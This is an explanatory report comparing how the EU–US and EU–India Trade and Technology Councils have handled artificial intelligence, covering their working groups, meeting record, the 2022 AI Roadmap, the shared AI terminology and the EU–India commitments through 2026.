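# The EU–India and EU–US Trade and Technology Councils compared on artificial intelligence

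## How the two councils are built and how often they have met

A Trade and Technology Council (TTC) is a standing forum in which European commissioners and the ministers of a partner country coordinate trade and technology policy. The European Union has set up two, one with the United States, which first met in September 2021, and one with India, which first met in May 2023. Officials do the technical work in working groups. The commissioners and ministers hold ministerial meetings, which normally end in a joint statement of what they have agreed. Both councils deal with artificial intelligence (AI) among many other subjects. The EU–US council produced a joint AI roadmap in 2022 and later a shared list of AI terms, and the EU–India council agreed in July 2026 to explore a roadmap of its own.

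The AI work of both councils draws on ideas that are also part of EU policy. "Trustworthy AI" is the EU's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. The US standards institute, NIST, uses the same term with its own list of characteristics, so the two sides can agree to a statement about trustworthy AI while meaning somewhat different things by it. A "risk-based approach" matches the duties or precautions for an AI system to the harm it could do, so software that screens job applicants needs many more than a spam filter. The EU made this approach binding with the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the Act, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, that can do many different tasks.

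### Why the EU wanted each council

Brattberg (2024), in *Adaptation or Atrophy?*, traces the proposal for the EU–US council to a paper in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, set out ideas for working with the incoming Biden administration. Relations had suffered during Donald Trump's first term, and Biden took office pledging "to repair and revitalize" the partnership (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council*, 2024). The Commission hoped for better access to the American market without reopening old trade disputes, and for a place to work out joint standards for new technologies. But the Biden administration, in Brattberg's account, mainly wanted the EU to align with it on China. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both sides urgently needed to work together on sanctions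 and export controls, and Brattberg counts the speed of that response among the council's clearest successes.

Von der Leyen and the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, agreed on the EU–India council on 25 April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. The Council of the EU's *Joint Statement on the establishment of the EU-India Trade and Technology Council* (2023) gives "rapid changes in the world's geopolitical environment" as the reason and names neither China nor Russia. Worry about both countries was plausibly a motive, given the date and the emphasis on resilient supply chains, but there is little direct evidence. For Russia there is little beyond the date, and for China the evidence comes largely from later commentary. The news agency IANS (2026), in *EU-India Trade and Technology Council Expands Cooperation*, relayed a report from The European Conservative that presented the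 council as part of a shift away from reliance on China and on the transatlantic relationship. India's foreign minister, Jaishankar (2026), in *Press remarks by EAM Dr. S. Jaishankar*, came close to saying the same after the July 2026 meeting when he spoke of "over dependence on limited sources of production" and of de-risking.

### Chairs and working groups

Secretary of State Antony Blinken, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Trade Representative Katherine Tai chaired the first EU–US meeting for the United States. Two executive vice-presidents of the European Commission represented the EU, Margrethe Vestager for competition and digital policy and Valdis Dombrovskis for trade. The Commission put the same two in charge of the EU side of the EU–India council when it announced that council in *EU-India* (2023). India, like the United States, had three representatives, its ministers for external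 affairs, for commerce and industry, and for electronics and information technology.

The line-up with India has changed since then. At the second meeting, Ekaterina Zaharieva, the commissioner for startups, research and innovation, joined the technology and trade commissioners as a third EU co-chair, according to the *Joint statement on the second meeting* (2025) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. At the third, a minister of state, a junior rank, replaced the cabinet minister who had held India's technology seat the year before, according to the *Brief on India-EU Bilateral Relations* from India's Ministry of External Affairs.

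The EU–US council divided its work among ten groups, each under a US agency and a Commission department. The European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council* gives their subjects:

1. Technology standards
2. Climate and clean tech
3. Secure supply chains
4. Security and competitiveness of information and communication technology
5. Data governance and technology platforms
6. Misuse of technology threatening security and human rights
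7. Export controls
8. Investment screening
9. Access to digital technologies for small and medium-sized firms
10. Global trade challenges

Working Group 1 had the main responsibility for AI. In their statement after the first meeting, ministers asked this group to coordinate on standards for critical and emerging technologies, including AI (White House, 2021). Officials would share information about technical proposals and look for opportunities to act together in international standards bodies. Working Group 6 had a smaller role, which was to address social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour, and to collaborate on projects for trustworthy AI.

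Putting AI under standards made agreement easier, because two governments can agree on how to measure a system's reliability even when their laws on that system differ widely. The ministers were careful to leave those laws alone, writing that cooperation was "without prejudice to the regulatory autonomy" of either side.

The EU–India council has three groups:

1. Strategic Technologies, Digital Governance and Digital Connectivity
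2. Green and Clean Energy Technologies
3. Trade, Investment and Resilient Value Chains

The first of these groups covers AI along with 5G and 6G, high-performance and quantum computing, semiconductors, cloud systems, cyber security, digital skills, digital platforms and start-ups. The EU and US had split these subjects among several groups. The terms of reference also allow the group to absorb an older EU–India task force on AI. They contain no clause on regulatory autonomy, and they list "rules and regulation" as a possible subject alongside research and capacity building. Nothing in the terms therefore prevents the EU and India from discussing the AI Act, but the group has many other subjects to cover.

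The councils also differ in their relation to trade agreements. The EU and the US were not negotiating a free trade agreement. CSIS's *The Fifth Ministerial of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council* states that the council did not replace the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership, the comprehensive agreement that had failed for lack of political support. The Commission was negotiating a free trade agreement with India at the same time, but the founders kept those talks separate from the EU–India council, which receives a report on their progress but does not conduct them. Other negotiators therefore handle most questions of access to the European market, the strongest inducement the EU has to offer.

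### Outside voices and the making of a joint statement

Both councils promised to consult business and civil society. After the first EU–US meeting, the two sides committed to naming contact points and holding regular exchanges with companies, unions, academics and non-profit organisations. Within three weeks, the Commission had opened an online consultation platform. But Brattberg found that firms and civil society groups felt cut off from the detailed discussions and gradually lost interest, even in fields such as AI and semiconductors, where private companies hold much of the expertise.

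The terms of reference with India provide for "structured and proactive stakeholder outreach" at all levels, and for a digital investment forum alongside ministerial meetings. According to the EEAS's *EU and India Host First Tech Business Forum in New Delhi* (2026), the council's first Tech Business Forum, which brought together companies, researchers, think tanks and civil society, was not held until 4 June 2026, three years after the first ministerial meeting.

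A joint statement has no legal force, but on the European side it still goes through the member states, which act through the Council of the EU. This is the institution in which national governments sit, and is separate from both TTCs. The Council of the EU's *Submission of the (draft) EU-US Joint Statement* (2022) documents the steps before the third EU–US ministerial meeting on 5 December 2022. The Commission notified the governments on 7 October that it intended to issue a statement, and briefed their ambassadors on 26 October. On 18 November it circulated a draft, with the 2022 AI Roadmap attached, and asked for endorsement under the procedure for non-binding instruments. The draft still had "[xyz]" in place of the subject of a joint pilot project on privacy, and the Commission warned that talks with the Americans could change the text further.

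The Commission followed the same process with India in 2026, on a tighter schedule. The Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to start discussions with India on a Joint Statement* (2026) dates from 7 June, five and a half weeks before the ministers met. A first draft was circulated on 19 June, and the listing for the Council of the EU's *Third Meeting of the India-EU Trade and Technology Council* (2026) shows three more documents under the same title, one from 6 July and two from 9 July.

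The EU's 27 member governments can object to any sentence on AI before a commissioner agrees to it. The US Congress, by contrast, had no formal role in approving the EU–US council's results, according to the Congressional Research Service, which asks whether a process run by the executive alone limits how long those results can last.

### The meeting record

| Council | Meeting | Date | Place | Months since the last one (approximate) |
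|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU–US | First | 29 September 2021 | Pittsburgh | |
| EU–US | Second | 15–16 May 2022 | Paris | 7½ |
| EU–US | Third | 5 December 2022 | College Park, Maryland | 6½ |
| EU–US | Fourth | 30–31 May 2023 | Luleå, Sweden | 6 |
| EU–US | Fifth | 30–31 January 2024 | Washington | 8 |
| EU–US | Sixth | 4–5 April 2024 | Leuven, Belgium | 2 |
| EU–India | First | May 2023 | Brussels | |
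| EU–India | Second | 28 February 2025 | New Delhi | 21 |
| EU–India | Third | 15 July 2026 | Brussels | 16½ |

The EU–US council met roughly twice a year. Its working groups therefore had to find something to announce about every six months on problems that cannot be solved quickly, which Brattberg lists among the reasons for the council's mixed performance. The fifth meeting ended without a joint statement, and each side published its own account.

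The EU–India council is supposed to meet at least once a year, in person or by video, but both gaps between its meetings have been longer than that. Elections in India and the EU fell within the first gap and may partly explain it. The second gap was shorter but still exceeded a year by more than four months.

All six EU–US meetings took place before the AI Act entered into force, while two of the three EU–India meetings came after, when European officials had a finished law to explain.

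### Where each council stands

When the EU–US council met in Leuven in April 2024, both sides were heading into elections. The Commission, quoted by Eunews, announced that they would "reflect on the lessons learned so far and possible ways forward". Trump won the US election that November, and the ministers have not met since. In *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (March 2025), the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM) judged an end to the meetings the most likely outcome. It thought the new administration would probably ignore the council until it lapsed rather than take the time to abolish it formally, which would require one side to terminate the cooperation officially.

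That forecast has proved correct. Thirty-two months after Leuven, neither side appears to have declared the council closed or replaced it. Brattberg thought some technical cooperation on digital issues might continue without ministers to direct it, but political discussions now take place elsewhere. The Council of the EU's *EU relations with the United States*, last reviewed in July 2026, covers the August 2025 tariff deal and a joint energy council but does not mention the TTC. When EU trade ministers discussed transatlantic trade on 30 November 2026, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer joined them by video link, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026).

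A revival of the EU–US council looks unlikely for now. In *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) describes a loss of trust that goes well beyond technology and identifies the White House's attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026 as the turning point for European officials. Scott still sees the two sides drawing closer on the substance of AI governance, but says politics keeps them from working on it together.

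EU and Indian leaders, by contrast, endorsed an upgrade of their council at a summit in New Delhi on 27 January 2026, and in July the ministers committed to finalising it by the end of the year. The Commission's press release, reposted in 1848's *EU and India strengthen strategic partnership with third Trade and Technology Council* (2026), points to more work on particular value chains (agri-food, pharmaceutical ingredients and clean energy technologies) and closer engagement with business. It lists AI as one of several technologies on which the two sides will "step up cooperation". They do not appear to have announced a finished upgrade by 7 December 2026.

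Modi's visit to Brussels on 16 and 17 December would be an obvious occasion for it, although the visit is mainly about the trade agreement. The two sides finished negotiating that agreement in January, and the Free Press Journal's *PM Modi To Begin Four-Nation Tour On December 10* (2026) gives 16 December as the expected signing date. The member states' ambassadors had the necessary draft decisions on their agenda for 9 December. After the signing, the agreement still needs the consent of the European Parliament, a final decision by the Council of the EU and ratification in India, according to Prokerala's *India-EU FTA nears signing stage ahead of PM Modi's Brussels visit* (2026).

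## What the EU–US council produced on AI

The EU–US council's main results on AI were the AI Roadmap, two editions of a shared terminology, and a dialogue between the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute, a body within NIST that studied the risks of advanced AI. Ministers adopted the Roadmap first, in December 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, and published it as the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022).

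### The 2022 AI Roadmap

In the Roadmap, the two sides accepted that they might disagree on law and named three possible differences: who should assess an AI system's risks, whether anyone should have a legal duty to set up a risk management system, and how far to rely on binding rules rather than voluntary measures. According to summaries in the appendix, the proposed AI Act would require high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to pass an assessment against set requirements before going on sale in the EU. The nearest American equivalent, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, was a voluntary guide described in its summary as "not a compliance mechanism".

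Officials looked instead for work that would be useful under either system, such as common ways of defining and measuring bias. Margrethe Vestager hoped companies could eventually comply with both systems using a "single set of tools", according to Science|Business' *EU and US set out plan to create rules of the road* (2022). The Roadmap assigns one expert group to shared terms, one to standards and tools, and one to monitoring and measuring risks.

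| Line of work | Short-term objectives | Long-term objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | Map the terms in key EU, US and international documents | Develop or revise a shared understanding of them |
| Standards | Survey international AI standards and each side's part in writing them; choose some for cooperation | Cooperate on those standards in international bodies |
| Tools | Agree on how to select and judge tools for trustworthy AI | Fill and maintain a shared repository of metrics and methods |
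| Risks | Settle the method for tracking existing risks and testing for new ones | Create benchmarks and evaluations; forecast future risks |

Neither set of objectives has dates or a budget.

Technical standards are written specifications, for example of how to test a system's accuracy. Experts, many from companies, draft them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The council could only coordinate what the two sides did there. The European Commission's *TTC Working Group 1* (2023), a short report on a stakeholder event, records that Commission and NIST officials said the council "will not produce standards". The officials planned to begin by identifying standards of interest to both sides on trustworthiness, bias and risk management.

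The repository was to be open to anyone online. A developer who wanted to measure a model's bias could have looked up a method selected by experts from both sides. But the EU and the US said that a metric's inclusion would not "constrain or prejudge" their regulatory activities, so using a listed metric would have given a company no legal assurance in either market.

For the third line of work, officials wanted a continually updated tracker of AI risks, based partly on reports of real incidents, and joint tests that measured more than accuracy. The tests would have to account for where a system is used, because an error rate that is harmless in film recommendations can be unacceptable in medical diagnosis.

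### How the experts made the shared terminology

On 31 May 2023, less than six months after the Roadmap, the terminology group issued the first edition of the *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, with 65 terms. The experts chose terms that were essential to understanding a risk-based approach to AI and whose definitions would advance EU–US cooperation. They then looked for existing definitions in official documents, international standards and academic work, and set an EU definition beside a US one. The final definition either combined the two or adopted one of them. For about twenty terms, the document lists no EU definition, and the final definition is the US one with few or no changes.

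The experts set aside any term that lawmakers or other institutions on either side were still defining, to avoid interfering with that work. These 41 "pending" terms included "artificial intelligence", "provider" and "foundation models". "Risk" and "harm" were also pending, although the Roadmap had singled them out for definition. The shared vocabulary for a risk-based approach therefore lacked a joint definition of risk. The two sides' existing concepts of risk were similar but not identical. NIST's draft framework combined the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, good or bad, while the proposed AI Act dealt only with the probability and severity of harm.

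The experts grouped the terms into five clusters:

| Cluster | Terms in 2023 | Added in 2024 | Amended in 2024 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lifecycle | 21 | 8 | 9 | Machine learning, synthetic data |
| Measurement | 6 | 0 | 1 | Accuracy, verification |
| Technical system attributes | 15 | 2 | 7 | Neural network, large language model |
| Governance | 2 | 0 | 1 | Auditability, standard |
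| Trustworthy | 21 | 3 | 6 | Robustness, discrimination |
| Total | 65 | 13 | 24 | |

Governance has only two terms, largely because the words that assign legal duties, such as "provider", "importer" and "conformity", were pending.

Outside experts could comment on the list of 65 terms for four weeks in October and November 2023, and they sent 34 contributions. Twenty-four of the terms received no comments, and the council's own experts took this as evidence of an emerging consensus. With so few contributions, the lack of comments could as easily mean that nobody had looked closely at those terms.

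The second edition came out for the April 2024 ministerial meeting. Its expert group had six members: three from NIST, one from the Commission, one from the Brussels think tank CEPS and one from InTouchAI.EU, an EU outreach project. They amended 24 terms and added 13. Nine of the additions, such as "prompt engineering" and "confabulation" (the invention of false but plausible answers), came from the consultation and the group's own discussions. The other four covered matters left pending in 2023: "training data", "deep fake", the life cycle of an AI system, and "AI system" itself, which replaced "artificial intelligence". "Risk" and "harm" still had no joint definition.

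### Whose wording went into the definitions

For "data poisoning", for example, the experts combined an EU definition with an American one and later revised the result. Data poisoning is an attack on the data from which an AI system learns. An attacker might add mislabelled photographs of road signs so that a driving system learns to misread them. The EU definition came from the EU High-Level Expert Group's checklist for trustworthy AI, and the American one from work by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt.

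| Version | Attacker | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU source | "Adversarial actor" | Attacks the training set | The system learns something it should not |
| US source | "Malicious users" | "Inject false training data" | Corrupts the learned model |
| First edition, 2023 | Malicious users | Inject false training data | Corrupts the model, so that the system learns something it should not |
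| Second edition, 2024 | "Malicious actors" | "Modify training data" | As in 2023 |

The 2023 definition takes most of its wording from the American definition and ends with the result described in the EU's. It was too narrow, because an employee or a data supplier can poison a dataset without being a user of the system, and an attacker can do damage by altering genuine data without adding anything false. The 2024 wording covers both cases. The experts cite a NIST publication on attacks against machine learning as their source, although the change from "users" to "actors" also restores the EU's original word. Both editions omit the EU source's point that some poisoning attacks give the attacker leverage over a system without aiming to change how it behaves.

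For other terms, the experts relied on one existing text. They took the definition of "profiling" from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and entered it in the US column as well. The definition of "autonomy" at first came from a working group of the US Department of Defense. In 2024 the experts simplified it and combined it with language from the AI Act on how far a system can operate without human intervention. Five of the six measurement terms came from the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. For "AI system" the experts used the definition of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries to which the US and most EU members belong.

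The EU entry for "safety" quoted AI researchers on accidents, or unintended harm that can occur when, for example, designers give a machine learning system the wrong objective. The final definition instead follows an ISO text from the US column, under which a system should not endanger life, health, property or the environment. It covers a wide range of harms but no longer mentions how a system might cause them.

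The experts defined "trustworthy AI" by listing the EU's three components (lawful, ethical and robust) and then NIST's characteristics, such as reliability, security and privacy, without really merging the two definitions. Since "lawful" means complying with all applicable laws, the same system could count as trustworthy in one market but not the other.

### Who has used the terms

The clearest case of official use of the council's AI definitions is a March 2024 report on AI accountability by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. The report's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) describes its definition of accountability as "closest to" the council's, which treats responsibility as part of accountability. It also cites a trade group, the Software & Information Industry Association, that had endorsed the council's definition.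 But NTIA took its definitions of "trustworthy AI" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses) from other sources, although the council had defined both. It also noted that a NIST glossary had a very similar definition of accountability, so the agency could have reached much the same wording without the council.

Comparable use of the list by European regulators or standards bodies is hard to find. Lawmakers had little reason to consult it, because the experts left out any term that was still being legislated. In 2024 the experts took "training data" and "deep fake" from the AI Act.

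### What became of the other promises

Apart from the terminology, the Roadmap's main promises left little on the public record.

| Promise | Public result |
|---|---|
| Three expert groups | At work by May 2023 |
| Shared terms | Two editions, May 2023 and April 2024 |
| Analysis of AI standards | Reported as done in May 2023; no public copy apparent |
| Public repository of metrics | None apparent |
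| Risk tracker | Promised again in May 2023 as a catalogue; none apparent |
| Joint tests | None apparent from the council itself |

In the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2023), ministers wrote that the expert groups had "mapped" each side's involvement in standards work, but they did not mention a publication. Digital Policy Alert's regulation database entry, *Issued US-EU Trade and Technology Council joint statement* (2023), however, describes the mapping as a published report.

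Little seems to have followed from it. In their April 2024 joint statement (White House, 2024), ministers gave charging systems for heavy vehicles, plastics recycling and 3D printing as examples of their successes on standards, but nothing on AI. Prospects for common AI standards worsened later that year. JTC 21, a committee of the European standards bodies, writes the technical standards that support the AI Act. According to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the committee declined to develop its standards on risk management and trustworthiness jointly with ISO and its sister body, the IEC, because of "the specificities of the European context". The EU and the US had planned to start with these two subjects and bias. Although the committee turned down international bodies rather than the United States, a joint ISO text would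 have been the most natural basis for a common standard.

The council's repository would largely have duplicated the OECD's public catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which may be a simpler explanation for why the repository is missing. Officials had seen it as a possible addition to the OECD's work, and by 2023 they were describing it as a longer-term project.

In May 2023 ministers promised a risk tracker, a catalogue of existing and emerging AI risks that would also cover generative AI, which produces text and images. In April 2024 they still called the Roadmap "essential", but the AI passage of their statement does not mention the catalogue, the repository or joint tests.

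The European Commission's factsheet from that month, *EU-US Trade and Technology Council (2021-2024)* (2024), does not list even the terminology among the council's milestones. It does list a joint study of AI's effects on the workforce. *Towards Strengthening the Transatlantic Tech Diplomacy* (Csernatoni, 2023) recounts that the study's authors asked ChatGPT to define AI and list its good and bad effects. The factsheet also credits the council with the first discussions of the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The council can deserve only part of that credit, since ministers were already referring to the G7's own AI process in May 2023.

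Joint research on uses of AI moved slowly. In January 2023, the Commission and the US government signed an arrangement covering five fields, including weather forecasting, health and agriculture. Fifteen months later, according to the White House, their working groups had defined milestones for future results in some of these fields.

### The dialogue between the two AI bodies

By 2024 each side had a new AI body with technical staff, and ministers turned to these bodies to advance the Roadmap. At the April meeting, the European AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute committed to a dialogue on subjects such as benchmarks, potential risks and future trends. Science|Business reported that they would work together on tools for evaluating AI models.

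The dialogue began in Washington on 11 July 2024, led by the directors of the two bodies, Elizabeth Kelly and Lucilla Sioli. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) gives three main topics:

- watermarking and other ways of identifying AI-generated content
- government computing infrastructure
- AI for the good of society, in particular weather modelling

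Benchmarks and model evaluation, the subjects closest to the Roadmap, were not among them. The participants agreed to explore good practice on watermarking and repeated their wish for an international network of similar bodies.

That network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. NIST lists the EU and the US among its ten initial members. The meeting also took up part of the July agenda, since one of its three tracks covered AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that participants also reviewed a safety testing exercise. The exercise is the closest equivalent to the joint tests in the Roadmap, but it was carried out by the network rather than the council.

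In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new tasks included guarding American technology against foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome. This made cooperation with the EU's AI Office awkward, since many of the models that the office oversees are American. It is unclear whether the dialogue between the two bodies continued after the change.

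### Common rules or compatible ones

Critics had doubts about the Roadmap from the start. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from powerful technologies, told Science|Business that its objectives on standards "lack concreteness". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a Washington think tank, objected that a roadmap does not by itself protect human rights. Csernatoni found that the council's results were sometimes less concrete or slower than people had expected. Csernatoni also found that the Roadmap dealt mostly with technical matters when it could have prohibited worrying uses such as facial recognition in public spaces.

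Supporters replied that the council had never set out to write common rules. According to Omaar's *The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council’s Joint AI Roadmap Provides Practical Steps*, the two sides wanted interoperable policies, which differ but work together because they are based on a shared understanding of key terms. The experts likewise did not intend their terminology as "complete harmonisation" of the two legal systems. The council recommitted to interoperability in January 2024, as Digital Policy Alert's *Announced US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) cooperation in AI governance* records. The Transatlantic Leadership Network's *Building a Transatlantic Consensus on AI Governance* (2023) called the AI results "timely, if less flashy", but warned that the plans would be difficult to put into practice.

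The reply answers the complaint about common rules, since nobody had promised any. But interoperability is also demanding. For a company to test a system once and use the result in both markets, the two sides need common terminology, metrics and test methods, and standards that both accept. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU hoped that common testing standards would lead to mutual recognition, under which each side accepts the other's tests. The council did not get close to that for AI. Omaar considered the standards work a "litmus test" of whether the council could deliver. On AI, that work is publicly known to have produced little more than a mapping exercise, which may never have been published.

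The criticism that the council was slow is weaker, because only sixteen months passed between the adoption of the Roadmap and the council's last meeting, and international standards often take several years to write. The experts completed two editions of the terminology in that time. Officials had left most of the harder work for the long term, and the ministerial meetings stopped before that work was reached.

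## What the EU–India council has produced on AI, item by item

The EU–India council's AI commitments are short passages in statements that cover many other subjects. Most concern building and using AI rather than defining and measuring it. The council has published nothing on AI comparable to the EU–US council's 2022 AI Roadmap or shared terminology.

### A place for AI in 2023

The founding statement of February 2023 assigned AI to the first working group but set no tasks. The terms of reference, which the Council of the EU circulated to member states, allow the group to discuss standards and certification for new technologies and the security implications of those technologies. Ministers were to agree on objectives later, and the group would then create "technical work strands" to meet them. In a July 2026 brief, India's Ministry of External Affairs notes that the council has taken over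 several earlier dialogues but does not name them, so it is unclear whether they include the older task force on AI.

The first ministerial meeting, on 16 May 2023, seems to have given later texts little to build on. In their February 2025 joint statement, published by the EEAS, ministers credited it with "political guidance for the way forward" and mentioned a video meeting on 24 November 2023 that reviewed the working groups' progress. The only earlier work they cited in their passage on AI was joint research using supercomputers to study natural hazards, climate change and bioinformatics.

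### The commitments of February 2025

At the second meeting, ministers reaffirmed their commitment to "safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric, sustainable and responsible" AI. The European AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's national AI programme, then agreed to do three things:

- deepen their cooperation and exchange information on "common open research questions for developing trustworthy AI"
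- cooperate more on large language models, the systems behind chatbots
- use AI for human development and the common good, including through joint projects to develop tools and frameworks for ethical and responsible AI

These commitments name the bodies responsible, which the founding terms had not done, but they have no deadline or budget. Ministers were more specific about other subjects at the same meeting. They expected to spend about €60 million on joint research into battery recycling, marine litter and hydrogen from waste, and they agreed on work plans for three supply chains.

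The EU and India do not appear to have published a joint tool or framework for responsible AI since then. Eleven months later, their leaders again listed large language models as a subject for cooperation but mentioned no results.

The EU–India sentence on the AI Office begins "with a view to ensuring continued and impactful cooperation on AI". The EU and the US opened their April 2024 sentence on the AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute in almost the same way. The Commission prepares the EU's draft statements for both councils, so it probably reused its own text.

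The rest of the American sentence set up a dialogue, which began three months later, while the rest of the Indian one refers to "encouraging an ecosystem of innovation" without setting up a dialogue. The public record shows no formal session between the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission.

### The AI Office's Indian counterparts

The IndiaAI Mission is a spending programme rather than a regulator. India Education Diary's *IndiaAI Mission and Sweden Discuss Strategic Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence and Digitalisation* (2026) notes that it is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. The same ministry fills India's technology seat on the council. The Indian cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 to pay for computing power, datasets, Indian-built models, training and support for start-ups. A smaller part deals with safe and trusted AI.

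Both the European AI Office and the mission promote the development of AI, but only the Office has legal powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. Their work overlaps most in research and innovation, which may explain why the 2025 commitments concentrate on those areas.

India's AI Safety Institute is part of the mission's work on safe and trusted AI. The government announced it in January 2025 as a network in which universities and other research institutions would do much of the work. Like the former US AI Safety Institute, which was the AI Office's American partner, it does research and has no power to regulate. It is therefore a closer equivalent to the US institute than the mission as a whole is. Ministers did not mention it when they met in February 2025.

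### The summit agenda of January 2026

The next commitments came from leaders rather than the council's ministers. At their summit in New Delhi, Modi, von der Leyen and António Costa, the president of the European Council, adopted an agenda for cooperation until 2030. The agenda's text is in the Council of the European Union's *EU-India Summit (New Delhi, 27 January 2026)* (2026).

The leaders brought in the Safety Institute alongside the AI Office and the IndiaAI Mission, and asked all three to collaborate more closely "to expand AI safety, testing, and evaluation". This is the EU–India commitment closest in subject to the 2022 AI Roadmap, but the leaders did not specify which systems to test or for which risks.

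The agenda covers language models in more detail than the 2025 statement. It adds training data, datasets for processing many languages, and AI for healthcare, agriculture and climate action. The EU has 24 official languages and India's constitution lists 22, so both have much more reason than the United States to want models that work well in languages other than English.

The leaders also promised to coordinate on AI governance at the United Nations and elsewhere, and to work together for a successful AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit was the only AI item with a date, and it took place as planned. The ministers had agreed in 2025 to collaborate on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement that includes commitments on AI governance.

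A footnote to the agenda rules out any financial commitment or legal obligation, but the EU–India council reviews its technology items, and senior officials can monitor them separately at the Strategic Partnership Review. AI should therefore stay on the council's agenda until 2030, although the individual AI commitments have no deadlines.

### The July 2026 meeting and the proposed roadmap

In July 2026 the ministers agreed to continue exchanging best practice on AI adoption, possibly with a focus on healthcare, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EU-India adopted a joint statement following Trade and Technology Council third meeting* (2026). They also agreed to "explore" a joint AI roadmap, which The Tribune's *India, EU reaffirm strategic partnership at 3rd Trade and Technology Council* included among the meeting's main points.

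Their joint statement also mentioned panels at the AI Impact Summit, one of which touched on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, a voluntary document that helps companies comply with the AI Act. The panels are a modest result, but they were held, whereas most of the council's AI commitments have not been carried out.

At their third ministerial meeting, thirty-eight months after their first, the EU and India agreed only to look into an AI roadmap. The EU and the US had adopted one at their own third meeting, fourteen months after their first. The EU and India do not appear to have announced what their roadmap would cover, who would write it or when it would be due. It could deal with testing, as the EU–US roadmap did, or with the use of AI in hospitals.

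The politicians gave the roadmap little prominence afterwards. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen and Commissioners Šefčovič and Zaharieva* does not mention it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, put AI first in a list of subjects with "concrete follow-up actions", but the actions that followed concerned semiconductors, telecoms, electronic signatures and the movement of skilled workers. Jaishankar did not mention AI. Virkkunen said the working groups had been told to treat the agreed actions as a priority and report regularly, which presumably applies to the roadmap too.

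An agreement to "explore" something can lead to results. In February 2025 the ministers agreed to explore common standards for charging electric vehicles, and in July 2026 they agreed to set up an innovation hub on the subject. The January 2026 summit launched exploratory talks on India joining Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Formal negotiations were due to open on 17 July, and *Ahead of PM Modi's visit, India, EU conclude negotiations on flagship research* (Jacob, 2026) reported that they had ended by early November.

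In both cases officials were working towards a clear goal, which was compatible chargers in one and membership of an existing programme in the other. The AI roadmap has no comparable goal yet, so its progress will depend on whether the two sides can agree on one.

There is little public sign of progress since July. Senior officials held the Strategic Partnership Review in New Delhi on 9 November and discussed how the January agenda was being carried out. IANS's *India and EU review FTA, investment pact, IMEC at Strategic Partnership meeting* (2026) quotes a joint press release that lists AI with quantum technologies, semiconductors, clean technology and biotechnology, nearly the same list as in the agenda. The quoted passages do not mention the roadmap, but a short press release could easily leave out preparatory work, so the omission does not show that the two sides have dropped the idea.

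The IndiaAI Mission has also been talking to individual EU countries. In September 2026 it discussed AI and digitalisation with a Swedish delegation, under a bilateral arrangement separate from the council.

### From trustworthy AI to adoption

The descriptions of AI have changed from one text to the next, along with the work that the two sides planned.

| Text | Kind of AI the two sides want | Main work on AI |
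|---|---|---|
| Founding terms, February 2023 | No description | Research, rules and capacity building, as possible subjects |
| Joint statement, February 2025 | "Safe, secure, trustworthy, human-centric, sustainable and responsible" | Research questions, language models, joint tools |
| Summit agenda, January 2026 | "Trustworthy, sustainable, human-centric" | Testing, datasets, uses in public services |
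| Joint statement, July 2026 | "Trustworthy" no longer appears in the AI paragraph | Best practice on adoption; a possible roadmap |

In July 2026 the ministers agreed to continue working mainly on AI adoption, which had not been among the AI commitments of 2025. Their AI paragraph did not use the word "trustworthy", perhaps only because it dealt with practical exchanges. But the ministers did not withdraw the commitment to trustworthy AI that the leaders had made less than six months earlier, in an agenda that runs until 2030.

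A longer-lasting difference is that the EU and the US built their Roadmap and terminology around a risk-based approach. The phrase does not appear in the EU–India founding terms, the 2025 statement or the January 2026 agenda. The EU and India have therefore used much of the EU's vocabulary for good AI without adopting, even in principle, the method the AI Act is based on.

### The two councils side by side

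In the table below, "matched" would mean that the EU and India have produced something comparable, "begun" means that some activity has taken place, and "promised" means that there is only a commitment.

| EU–US item | Result with the US | Closest counterpart with India | Status with India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | Adopted in December 2022 | Agreement to explore one, July 2026 | Promised, but only to explore |
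| Expert groups | Three, at work by May 2023 | None for AI alone; the first working group covers it | Absent |
| Shared terms | Two editions | None | Absent |
| Standards analysis | Reported as done | None; the founding terms allow talks on standards | Absent |
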